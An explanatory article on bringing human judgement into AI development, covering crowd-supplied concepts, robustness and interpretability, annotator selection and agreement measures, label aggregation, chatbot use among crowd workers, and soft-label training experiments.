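# Using human judgement across AI development to improve robustness and interpretability

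## What human judgement could add beyond labelling

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A person records what a photograph, a sentence or a medical scan contains, and developers train a model to give the same answers. Developers often collect labels from a crowd of people, usually working online and paid by the task, and combine their answers. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, calls all such work crowdsourcing, whether the workers are paid or volunteers, experts or not. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform researchers used most at the time, a requester posts a small task with a price, a worker completes it, and the requester approves the work and pays.

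Besides labelling data, people could specify what a model should know before it is trained, look for its mistakes, and describe what it has learned. In *What can crowd computing do for the next generation of AI systems?*, presented at a workshop in December 2020, Gadiraju and Yang (2020) argued that using human judgement at other stages of development could make models more robust, so that they keep working when their inputs change, and more interpretable, so that people can understand what they have learned.

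### The argument for concepts

Gadiraju and Yang use "crowd computing" to mean engaging large numbers of people in tasks on data and in user studies. Their argument starts from the problem that models often learn patterns that hold in their training data by accident, and then fail on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs from a different source or population. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of such shallow learning. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out among a fox, a starfish and a cat, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

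Gadiraju and Yang's remedy is explicit knowledge of the kind used in older, symbolic AI. Many researchers already wanted to combine such knowledge with deep learning, but few had asked which knowledge a system needs or where it would come from. Earlier research on expert systems, programs that reasoned from stored knowledge, had shown that a single task can require more knowledge than existing databases hold or individuals can supply, but a large crowd on the web might be able to provide enough.

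The usual crowd task has the wrong form for this because it deals with one item at a time. Suppose an image model lacks the concept of a vehicle lying on its side. It may then make a separate error on every photograph of an overturned lorry, and a crowd that corrects the photographs one by one repeats the same correction many times. Gadiraju and Yang make this point about errors that a model makes with high confidence. They attribute these errors to concepts that are missing or rare in the model. They also doubt that extra examples solve the problem, since the model that learns from them is as shallow as before.

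People should therefore contribute concepts, which are properties they can name, such as "striped" or "has wings". Gadiraju and Yang call this "crowd conceptual computing" and apply it to interpretability too. Some of the tools they reviewed highlighted words or pixels, and readers had to work out what the highlights meant. Others showed sample image patches, which readers cannot use to check several concepts at once, such as whether the model still identifies a zebra when the stripes are visible but the legs are not. People who name the highlighted parts would supply the missing concepts.

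This vision paper contains no experiments. Gadiraju and Yang did not ask a crowd for concepts, put any into a model, or compare their cost with that of ordinary labels. Whether concepts save money depends on how many errors share one missing concept and how much more a usable concept costs than a label, and they estimate neither. They describe the work as complex, open-ended and dependent on the workers' creativity, so the cost per concept could be high.

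Parts of the idea were also older. Vaughan had listed four uses of crowds in machine learning: producing data, evaluating and debugging models, combining people with algorithms in hybrid systems, and running experiments on how people behave towards algorithms. A 2015 system called Flock asked crowd workers to suggest features that might predict an answer, then used a learning algorithm to weigh them. Wang, Guo and Chen (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, report that Flock worked better than machine learning alone. The new element in 2020 was the argument that human contributions at the level of concepts could improve both robustness and interpretability.

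### Robustness

A model is robust only to particular changes. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, define robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably under specified changes in its input. For example, a model that handles fog well may still mistake a forged road sign for a real one.

Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate changes. An attacker takes an input x and searches for a nearby input x′ that gets a different answer:

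f(x′) ≠ f(x), with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, d measures the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. For an image, d can be the number of values that differ, the straight-line distance, or the largest change to any single value. Natural robustness concerns non-malicious changes, such as sensor noise, image compression, poor light, weather or gradual drift. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) cites one adversarial and one natural failure of Tesla's driver-assistance software. In a demonstration, stickers on the ground fooled Autopilot, and in another case Full Self-Driving mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

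The formula does not specify which changes should leave the answer the same, so people have to decide. Replacing one word in a film review can be harmless or can reverse the review's meaning. Researchers who generate attacks on text therefore write constraints to keep the altered sentences realistic, but Tocchetti and colleagues found little work that checked whether readers found them realistic.

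### Interpretability and its link to robustness

Researchers call interpretability local when it concerns a single output and global when it concerns how a model handles a whole class of inputs. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a local example from a model that checks claims against written evidence. An attribution method estimates how much each word contributed to the verdict, and it might score "Rodney", "California" and "USA" highest. These scores do not show that "Rodney" in the claim matched "Rodney" in the evidence, although that match partly supports the verdict.

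Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) give a global example in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which examined how an image classifier arranged pictures internally. The classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they shared texture, colour or background. From this, a person can infer that the model lacks a general notion of an animal, and expect it to have trouble with other animals that resemble their surroundings. Gadiraju and Yang link robustness and interpretability through this kind of inference, in which inspecting what a model has learned helps to identify what it has not learned.

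The inference can identify a fault but does not repair it. A model that people can read easily may still fail on unfamiliar inputs, and a robust model may be opaque. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2022 survey, reports that studies combining interpretability and robustness all assume that a model whose features match human reasoning should be more robust. The results it reviews are mixed. Language models that select a rationale, the part of the text that supports the answer, resisted certain attacks better than other models but remained brittle in other situations. Nourelahi and colleagues compared methods for handling out-of-distribution data and found no model that was consistently better both on such data and at using the features people would expect.

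### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it matches the reasons people would give, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasoning the model never used.

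They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. So better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Sun treats usefulness as a third quality of an explanation, separate from the other two.

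Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. This limits what a crowd can contribute, since its approval measures plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes another common test that also measures plausibility, in which researchers compare the words a model highlights with the words that people marked. Tests of faithfulness have to work on the model itself, for example by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the output changes. People can still take part in a test where they predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, because their predictions can be checked against the real output.

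Gadiraju and Yang say a good explanation should fit the concepts people think in and answer flexible questions. Both requirements concern the reader, so an explanation could meet them and still be unfaithful to the model. Concepts named by crowd workers therefore need a separate check against the model.

### Where judgement can enter

Researchers use the term "human-in-the-loop machine learning" for methods that involve people in building a model. Wang and colleagues apply it to the whole cycle, from data collection to the use of the results. In many cases, though, the feedback is simply a person labelling new data, according to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts that a model that learns from repeated feedback is in a real loop, but warns that such loops do not exist to provide oversight.

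Wang and colleagues divide the cycle into preparing data, constructing features and training the model, and assessing and explaining it. Yang, Bozzon and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, describe a further role after release, when people take over work that the model cannot do well enough. A finer division looks like this:

| Stage | Question for people | Form of judgement | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
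| Specifying the task | What should the model know? | Concepts, facts, rules | Both |
| Collecting data | What is the right answer, and do people agree on it? | Labels, soft labels | Robustness |
| Training | Which evidence counts? Which output is better? | Rationales, comparisons | Both |
| Testing | Where does the model fail, and what has it learned? | Error reports, names for concepts | Both |
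| Use after release | What is the answer where the model is likely to be wrong? | Decisions on single cases | Robustness of the whole system |

Different people can contribute at different stages. For assessment and explanation, Wang and colleagues list engineers and domain experts but not crowd workers, whom Gadiraju and Yang wanted to involve at these stages. Yet by 2018 Vaughan had found crowd workers rating explanations of predictions, judging whether the topics a model found in documents were coherent, and helping to debug the parts of a computer-vision system.

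### What researchers had tried

In their 2022 survey of research on robustness, Tocchetti and colleagues found that human-centred work was largely absent, even though their search terms included "human computation", "human knowledge" and "human-in-the-loop". They collected about 100,000 search results, kept papers from January 2012 to July 2022, analysed 560 and summarised 380. Elsewhere in machine learning, they found methods that involved people at several stages, but these were designed to improve performance on the test set. This differs from improving robustness because a test set often comes from the same source as the training data, and a model can score well on it partly by relying on accidental patterns.

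Their wording is sometimes too strong. They write that none of those methods had considered robustness, but the survey describes exceptions, including training on soft labels (which record the share of people who chose each answer) and training on people's rationales. The survey is also not independent support for the 2020 proposal, because Yang is an author of both. The claim in the 2025 version is more moderate: studies that involve people exist, but they are a minority and tend to disregard the practical difficulties of such work.

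Since 2022, human comparisons of outputs have become a standard part of training language models. Some newer work on images uses human judgement to improve robustness directly. In *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025), people explain why a prediction is wrong, for instance because the model relied on texture instead of an object's boundary, so that one correction can apply to more than one image.

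The study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, published in *Nature* in November 2025, is more relevant to the 2020 argument. They began with millions of human choices of the odd one out among three images. These choices covered only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a large vision model without overfitting. So they left one such model unchanged and fitted a small transformation on top of it, which adjusted the distances between images to reproduce people's choices and uncertainty. On unseen triplets, this "teacher" agreed with people 61.7% of the time, close to the ceiling of about 66.7% set by disagreement among people. The researchers then used the teacher to judge triplets from a million other images and trained further models on its answers. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models also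 did better when test images came from different subpopulations than the training images. These results show gains in natural robustness, but the researchers did not test deliberate attacks or whether people understood the new models any better.

The result supports Gadiraju and Yang's view of what was missing, because the training narrowed a gap at the level of concepts. Afterwards, representations of lizards were near those of other animals and further from those of fruit. But the result counts against their view of how to fill such a gap, since no participant had to name a concept. People made simple choices about single sets of images, and a model extended those choices to far more images than people could have judged. The method also copies any flaws in those choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgements contain errors and contradictions and may vary between cultures,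 so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable.

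## Choosing the judges and combining their answers

Asking more people, or more careful ones, can reduce errors in human judgements, but it does not settle questions on which careful people disagree. Both error and disagreement produce conflicting answers, so developers have to plan how they collect judgements in order to tell the two apart.

### Crowd workers, experts and the people affected

Crowd workers suit questions that most people can answer from ordinary experience, such as whether a photograph contains a tree. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2008 in which the combined answers of non-experts matched expert quality on several language tasks. Questions that depend on training, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, need experts. The people a model affects may notice things that both groups miss. For example, Goyal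 and colleagues found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments significantly differently from raters who belonged to neither group.

The choice of judges can change many labels. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared in-house safety experts with a crowd on 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a 2022 chatbot into unsafe replies. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. A filter trained on the crowd's labels would probably block fewer replies than one trained on the experts' labels. The figures do not show which group was right, and since these experts also write the guidelines for raters, they may have applied a stricter rule. A developer who expects such a gap can have both groups label the same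 small sample before paying for the whole set.

### Instructions, pilots, pay and check questions

Good instructions define each answer and give people an option for items that fit none of them. The DICES raters first recorded whether a conversation was understandable and on a topic they knew. They then answered separate questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and could choose "unsure", or "other" for reasons not listed. The separate questions let the researchers see why a rater judged a conversation unsafe.

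A pilot is a small trial that shows which questions people misread and how long the work takes. It should use the same kind of people as the real task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) piloted a survey with 88 student volunteers, some of whom they told to use a language model. The two groups answered one question differently, which gave the researchers the idea for an extra check question. But the students did not behave like paid online participants, who often browsed other websites during the survey.

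The time people took in the pilot can also be used to work out the hourly rate. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey and $2.50 for a ten-minute one, or $15 an hour. They also paid people they suspected of using a language model. Some researchers have tried to make pay depend on quality even when nobody knows the right answer. Vaughan describes "peer prediction", in which a worker's payment depends on their own answers and those of other workers. A crude version that only rewarded agreement would penalise workers who honestly disagreed with the majority.

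Platforms let requesters filter workers by the share of their past work that other requesters approved. Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Human Computation* that this excludes new workers and is a poor guide when the earlier tasks were different. Check questions, which are items with known answers mixed in among the others, measure performance on the task itself. The requester can stop people who do badly on them or discard their work. Someone who guesses between two answers is right about half the time, so a score near zero suggests a misunderstanding, such as ticking "junk mail" when the instruction was to tick "normal mail". The requester can then reverse that person's answers and keep them.

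A check question needs an answer that no careful person would dispute. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that there is typically no such answer when people say which of two outputs they prefer. Requesters then have to rely on how raters behave. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 US raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Removing raters for repeating a label is risky, because a person with a strict and sincere view may also give nearly the same answer every time.

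### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two judges each mark 90% of a chatbot's replies as safe. Even if both chose those replies at random, they would agree on 82% of all the replies on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

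α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce from the same mix of answers. If the two judges agree on 84% of the replies, Dₒ is 0.16. With a Dₑ of 0.18, alpha is only about 0.11. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when the judges disagree more than chance would predict. When judges rate on a scale, larger gaps between their ratings count for more. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good, and data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

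The intraclass correlation applies to numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = V(items) / [V(items) + V(judges) + V(rest)]

V(judges) is the variation from some judges scoring consistently higher than others, and V(rest) includes slips and disagreements about particular items. Under a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and higher values excellent.

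A low agreement statistic has several possible causes. Careless judges fail check questions and contradict themselves when they see the same item twice. If the task is unclear, disagreement is concentrated in particular questions and falls when the developer rewrites them. If the judges hold different views, each one answers consistently, can give reasons, and still disagrees with the others after the question is clarified. The statistic can also be low because the items are nearly alike, which leaves little variation for the judges to agree about.

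### Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. If three judges answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

The gain from majority voting depends on the judges making independent errors. If a misleading instruction makes all three judges fail on the same 20% of items, every vote is unanimous and the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one judge. Partly shared errors remove part of the gain. If all judges fail on the same 10% of items and err independently on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall, a majority of three is right 86.9% of the time, and adding judges cannot raise this above 90%. Agreement statistics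 do not reveal shared errors, because judges who make the same mistake agree with each other.

Majority voting also gives careful and careless workers equal weight. Dawid and Skene proposed a remedy in 1979, and much of the later research that Vaughan reviews builds on it. Their method estimates the right answers and each worker's quality together, without needing items with known answers. It describes each worker with a "confusion matrix", a table of how often the worker gives each possible answer for each true answer.

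1. Give every item a provisional label by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and use them to fill in each worker's table.
3. Treat the tables as correct, and work out the most likely label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

Suppose the tables show that Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time. On one item, Ana answers yes and the other two answer no. If yes and no are equally common, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 when the truth is yes, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 when it is no. Yes is four times as likely, so Ana's answer outweighs the other two. A worker who guesses at random would have no influence, but one who always swaps two labels would still be useful, because the table shows how to reverse the answers.

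Vaughan cites a comparison of seventeen such algorithms in which different ones did best on different data sets and the original was fairly robust. But the basic method assumes that workers err independently and that every item has one right answer. If most workers share an error, step 1 puts it into the labels and step 2 then marks down the workers who were right. Kashima and colleagues list later models that allow for groups of similar workers and for correlated answers. If every worker makes the same error, none of these models can detect it from the answers alone. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as items with known answers.

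### Three psychiatrists

Experts can also disagree about what the right answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales, scoring practice items and discussing their differences. Each then independently rated every response on eight factors, such as potential harm, correctness and empathy, using five-point scales with a written description of each point.

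The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor on every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall correlation from 0.269 to 0.525, which is still only fair. Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, and their figures mostly support this. Ratings deviated from their average by 0.598 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 on responses about ADHD. The deviation was marginally higher, at 0.602, on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations.

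In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, Expert B whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and Expert C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. They disagreed most about whether a response made the limits of an AI clear (alpha = −0.203). Expert C gave 92% of the responses a 2 on this factor because they did not state outright that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that Expert A gave a 4.

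Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve such disagreement. An average of A and C matches neither psychiatrist's judgement, and a model trained on it learns that compromise. They doubt that further discussion would help, because the experts could agree only if someone were pressed to give up a defensible view. They want experts to state their approach before they start, and developers to keep the ratings linked to it. Developers would measure agreement on each factor and average the ratings only where agreement is adequate. The Dawid-Skene method would be a poor substitute here because it would give little weight to Expert C's nearly constant score, which reflects a clear position but gives little information about which response is better.

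Some of this disagreement may be easier to resolve than Jafari and colleagues suggest. The rating scale used a single score for whether a response states that it comes from an AI and whether it ought to. Experts A and C could probably agree on the factual question, even if they disagree about values. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scales. Its methods section gives 5 as the best score on every factor, but in its results higher harm scores mean more harm, so it is unclear whether Expert C found the responses more dangerous than the other experts did.

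Each clinical philosophy was also represented by only one of the three raters, so the study's results cannot show whether a rater's judgements reflect the philosophy or personal habits. All three had trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so how consistently they would rate the same response is unknown. Jafari and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof that other panels need to replicate. They add that patients, caregivers and community health workers might have still other views of what a good response is.

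### Differences between groups of people

A larger panel can show whether disagreement is related to raters' demographic groups. Aroyo and colleagues recruited US raters across age and ethnic groups for the 350 DICES conversations. The 104 raters who remained after the quality check had all rated every conversation, whereas most such tasks use three to five raters. About 60% of the individual ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

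Agreement within groups depended on the measure. On a standard measure of inter-rater agreement, Latine raters agreed significantly more than other groups did. On two measures of how far answers concentrated on one option, White raters agreed significantly more than others and multiracial raters significantly less. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict disagreement about safety. Aroyo and colleagues, who are more cautious, found that some demographic traits mattered more than others and could not fully separate sincere differences from mistakes or poor task design. The groups were also small, with only 13 multiracial raters left after the quality check. A balanced panel therefore reveals differences between groups, but a person's group only weakly predicts their judgement.

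### The supply of judges in 2026

For two decades, researchers could recruit crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), it closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth for labelling and Augmented AI for human review, lost access to the same workers. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason and named no replacement. Amazon had advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that this count was not recent. An organiser of its workers said the platform had been declining for years as people moved to competitors. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people for similar work.

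Many Mechanical Turk workers had begun to use language models before the platform closed. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave workers a summarisation task and estimated from their keystrokes and text that 33 to 46% had used a language model. Language models are unusually well suited to summarising, so the figure may not apply to other tasks. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on two platforms and flagged 83.7% of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk but only 8% of 50 on Prolific, though they had no independent proof of who had used a model.

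The best measurement so far of AI use in online studies comes from Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their Prolific records. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise. Although 68% of these people had used it for a submission at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks. The true rate could be higher because most of these people also used other AI services, but the rate across Prolific could be lower because the sample contained only regular ChatGPT users.

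Chatbot use makes voting less reliable because judges who use the same chatbot share its errors. If two of three judges paste answers from the same chatbot, they will usually outvote the third, and the majority will be about as accurate as the chatbot. Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot answers to a written question were more alike than the other answers, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347.

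### What detection achieves

Xu and Malkin suspected people of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, pasted into every written answer, or admitted using a model. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were then of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds reported seeing answers written by language models, and 64% of those 44 treated unusually fast completion as a sign. Xu and Malkin's data do not support this, since suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else.

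Detection also has little effect if nobody acts on it. Requesters paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 where the instructions prohibited AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed formats. Labels usually take this form, but Prolific's tool for detecting language-model use checks only open-ended answers. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining quality signals across each worker's tasks, because a few workers account for most of the problem.

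AI agents, programs that can complete a whole survey on their own, are harder to catch with a single check. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of agent 40 times each. Every kind failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all of them. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people. Some agents ran on a home computer for the price of electricity, so low pay per survey may not deter their use for long. Other checks can work well for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment in which 98% of people on Prolific passed a video check that only 17% of agents passed.

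### Pay and working conditions

Mechanical Turk tasks often paid a few cents. Specialist work can now pay far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. Advertised rates do not show monthly earnings, because the work can stop without notice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer it calls Katya. After seeing an advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour, she took work through Mercor, which reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Managers paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. They never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

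Working conditions can also affect judgements. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, US data workers complain of low wages, unpaid training time, time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics. The last three could plausibly produce the careless or inconsistent answers that lower agreement, and a developer who looks only at the answers might blame the workers.

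Monitoring might expose chatbot use, but it also burdens workers. Katya had to install monitoring software before she could start. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about tracking and identity checks on Scale AI's Outlier platform. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports Scale AI's reply that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. By early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

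## Collecting labels that record disagreement

When careful judges disagree, a majority vote keeps one answer and discards the rest. Developers can instead train on a soft label, which records the share of people who chose each answer. Suppose 100 people judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. 62 say it does, 25 say it may or may not be true, and 13 say the first sentence contradicts it. The soft label is 0.62/0.25/0.13. An ordinary "hard" label records only that the second sentence follows, just as if all 100 people had agreed.

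### How training on soft labels works

A classifier gives a probability to each possible answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that grows as these probabilities move away from the target. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

L(p, q) = − Σ p(c) log q(c)

Here p(c) is the target's share for answer c, q(c) is the model's probability for that answer, and the sum runs over all answers. With a hard label, p is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others, so the sum depends only on the model's probability for the majority answer. The table compares two predictions for the pair of sentences above.

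| Prediction | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.76 |
| 0.62 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

A prediction scores well against the majority label when it is nearly certain of that answer, and against the soft label when it matches how people's answers split. Nearly all of the 1.76 loss comes from giving 1% each to two answers that together were chosen by 38% of people.

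Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, separate the soft-label loss into two parts:

L(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) measures how spread out people's answers are, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence measures how far the prediction is from the split in those answers, and is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, the entropy is 0.91, so the second prediction has the lowest possible loss and the first prediction's loss is 0.85 higher.

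*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) argues for using this loss. A developer wants a low average loss on the answers that people will give to new items. If people's answers to an item vary, that average weights the loss for each answer by the probability that someone gives it, which is the formula above with p as the split. A single majority label leads to the same result only if people never disagree about the item.

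Singh and colleagues go further and call the split in judges' answers the correct target wherever judges legitimately disagree. That is reasonable for politeness, where there may be no fact beyond what people think. But a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat no matter how many people say "dog", so its soft label is better understood as a record of which mistakes are easy to make. Soft labels also preserve careless answers. If one judge in ten clicks at random among three options, an item on which everyone else agrees gets about 0.93/0.03/0.03. Check questions therefore still matter when the developer wants to keep the disagreement.

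### Photographs with fifty judgements each

Peterson and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck. They recruited 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom sorted 200 photographs. After removing 14 people who failed check questions, they had 511,400 judgements on 10,000 photographs, or about 51 for each. They named the resulting soft labels CIFAR-10H.

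They then trained eight neural network designs twice, once on the original hard labels and once on the soft labels. On other CIFAR-10 photographs, average accuracy rose from 83.5% with hard labels to 84.5% with soft labels. The most distant test set contained animals and objects outside the original categories' usual range, such as ibexes labelled as deer and zebras labelled as horses. Accuracy on that set rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Every network did better with soft labels on every test set, and the gain was larger on the distant photographs, as Peterson and colleagues had predicted.

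The loss improved more than the accuracy, falling by 38% on the distant set. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This helps people who use a network's confidence to decide which outputs to check.

The photographs were unusually suitable for the experiment. Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because they measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct objects. Even so, about 30% of the photographs accounted for most of the disagreement, and the soft labels for the rest are nearly the same as hard ones.

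Peterson and colleagues also trained the networks on another 50,000 photographs and then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. This method changes every pixel value once, by a small fixed amount, in the direction that increases the loss. After the attack, the loss of the networks trained on soft labels was roughly half that of the others. Soft labels gave higher accuracy in five of the eight designs, lower accuracy in two and the same accuracy in one. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%, and no network exceeded 39% accuracy.

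A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, repeats small changes of this kind many times. It reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on hard labels and 1% for those trained on soft labels. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the loss rose more slowly with soft labels and conclude that such networks take much more effort to attack. But the attack produced a wrong answer almost every time in both cases. A network that is less confident in general has a lower loss when it is wrong, so the lower loss is weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

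A later experiment supports this doubt. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) replaced the hard labels of 900 mostly disputed photographs in a larger training set. With CIFAR-10H labels, the average loss after the single-step attack fell from 15.5 to 8.8. With labels that gave all ten categories equal shares, and so contained no human judgement, it still fell to 10.2, and the margins of error overlapped. They also tried the stronger attack but found the measure too unstable to report.

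### Separating disagreement from corrected labels

New judgements can correct labels as well as record disagreement. Some original labels are wrong, and the most common answer among fifty new judgements will often be right. A network trained on soft labels may then improve because of these corrections rather than the recorded disagreement. Peterson and colleagues compared soft labels with the original hard labels, so their main experiment could not separate the two effects.

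Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, added the missing comparison. They trained small networks on the original labels, on the majority answer from new judgements, and on soft labels from the same new judgements. Comparing the first two results shows the effect of relabelling, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the disagreement itself.

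The researchers used about 5,500 images of digits, chosen to include many hard ones. Some were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The rest were artificial images that blended two digits, which an existing classifier had labelled. They recruited 480 people on Prolific, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Each image received three to ten judgements, about six on average. The majority judgement differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the artificial ones.

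| Images | Gain from relabelling (points of accuracy) | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, judges unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, judges divided | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Artificial, judges unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Artificial, judges divided | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

The ranges cover three network designs. The objection is correct where the original labels were poor, as with the artificial digits that people agreed about. Relabelling produced most of the gain on those digits but little on handwritten digits, where the soft labels added a few points. Several of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

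The larger benefit was a closer match between the networks' probabilities and people's answers on disputed images. For the most capable network on disputed handwritten digits, the KL divergence was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority and 0.67 with soft labels. On undisputed digits, all three were close to 0.18. Soft-label training directly reduces the KL divergence, so some advantage on this measure is unsurprising. Pavlovic and colleagues found the same pattern on disputed images with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities.

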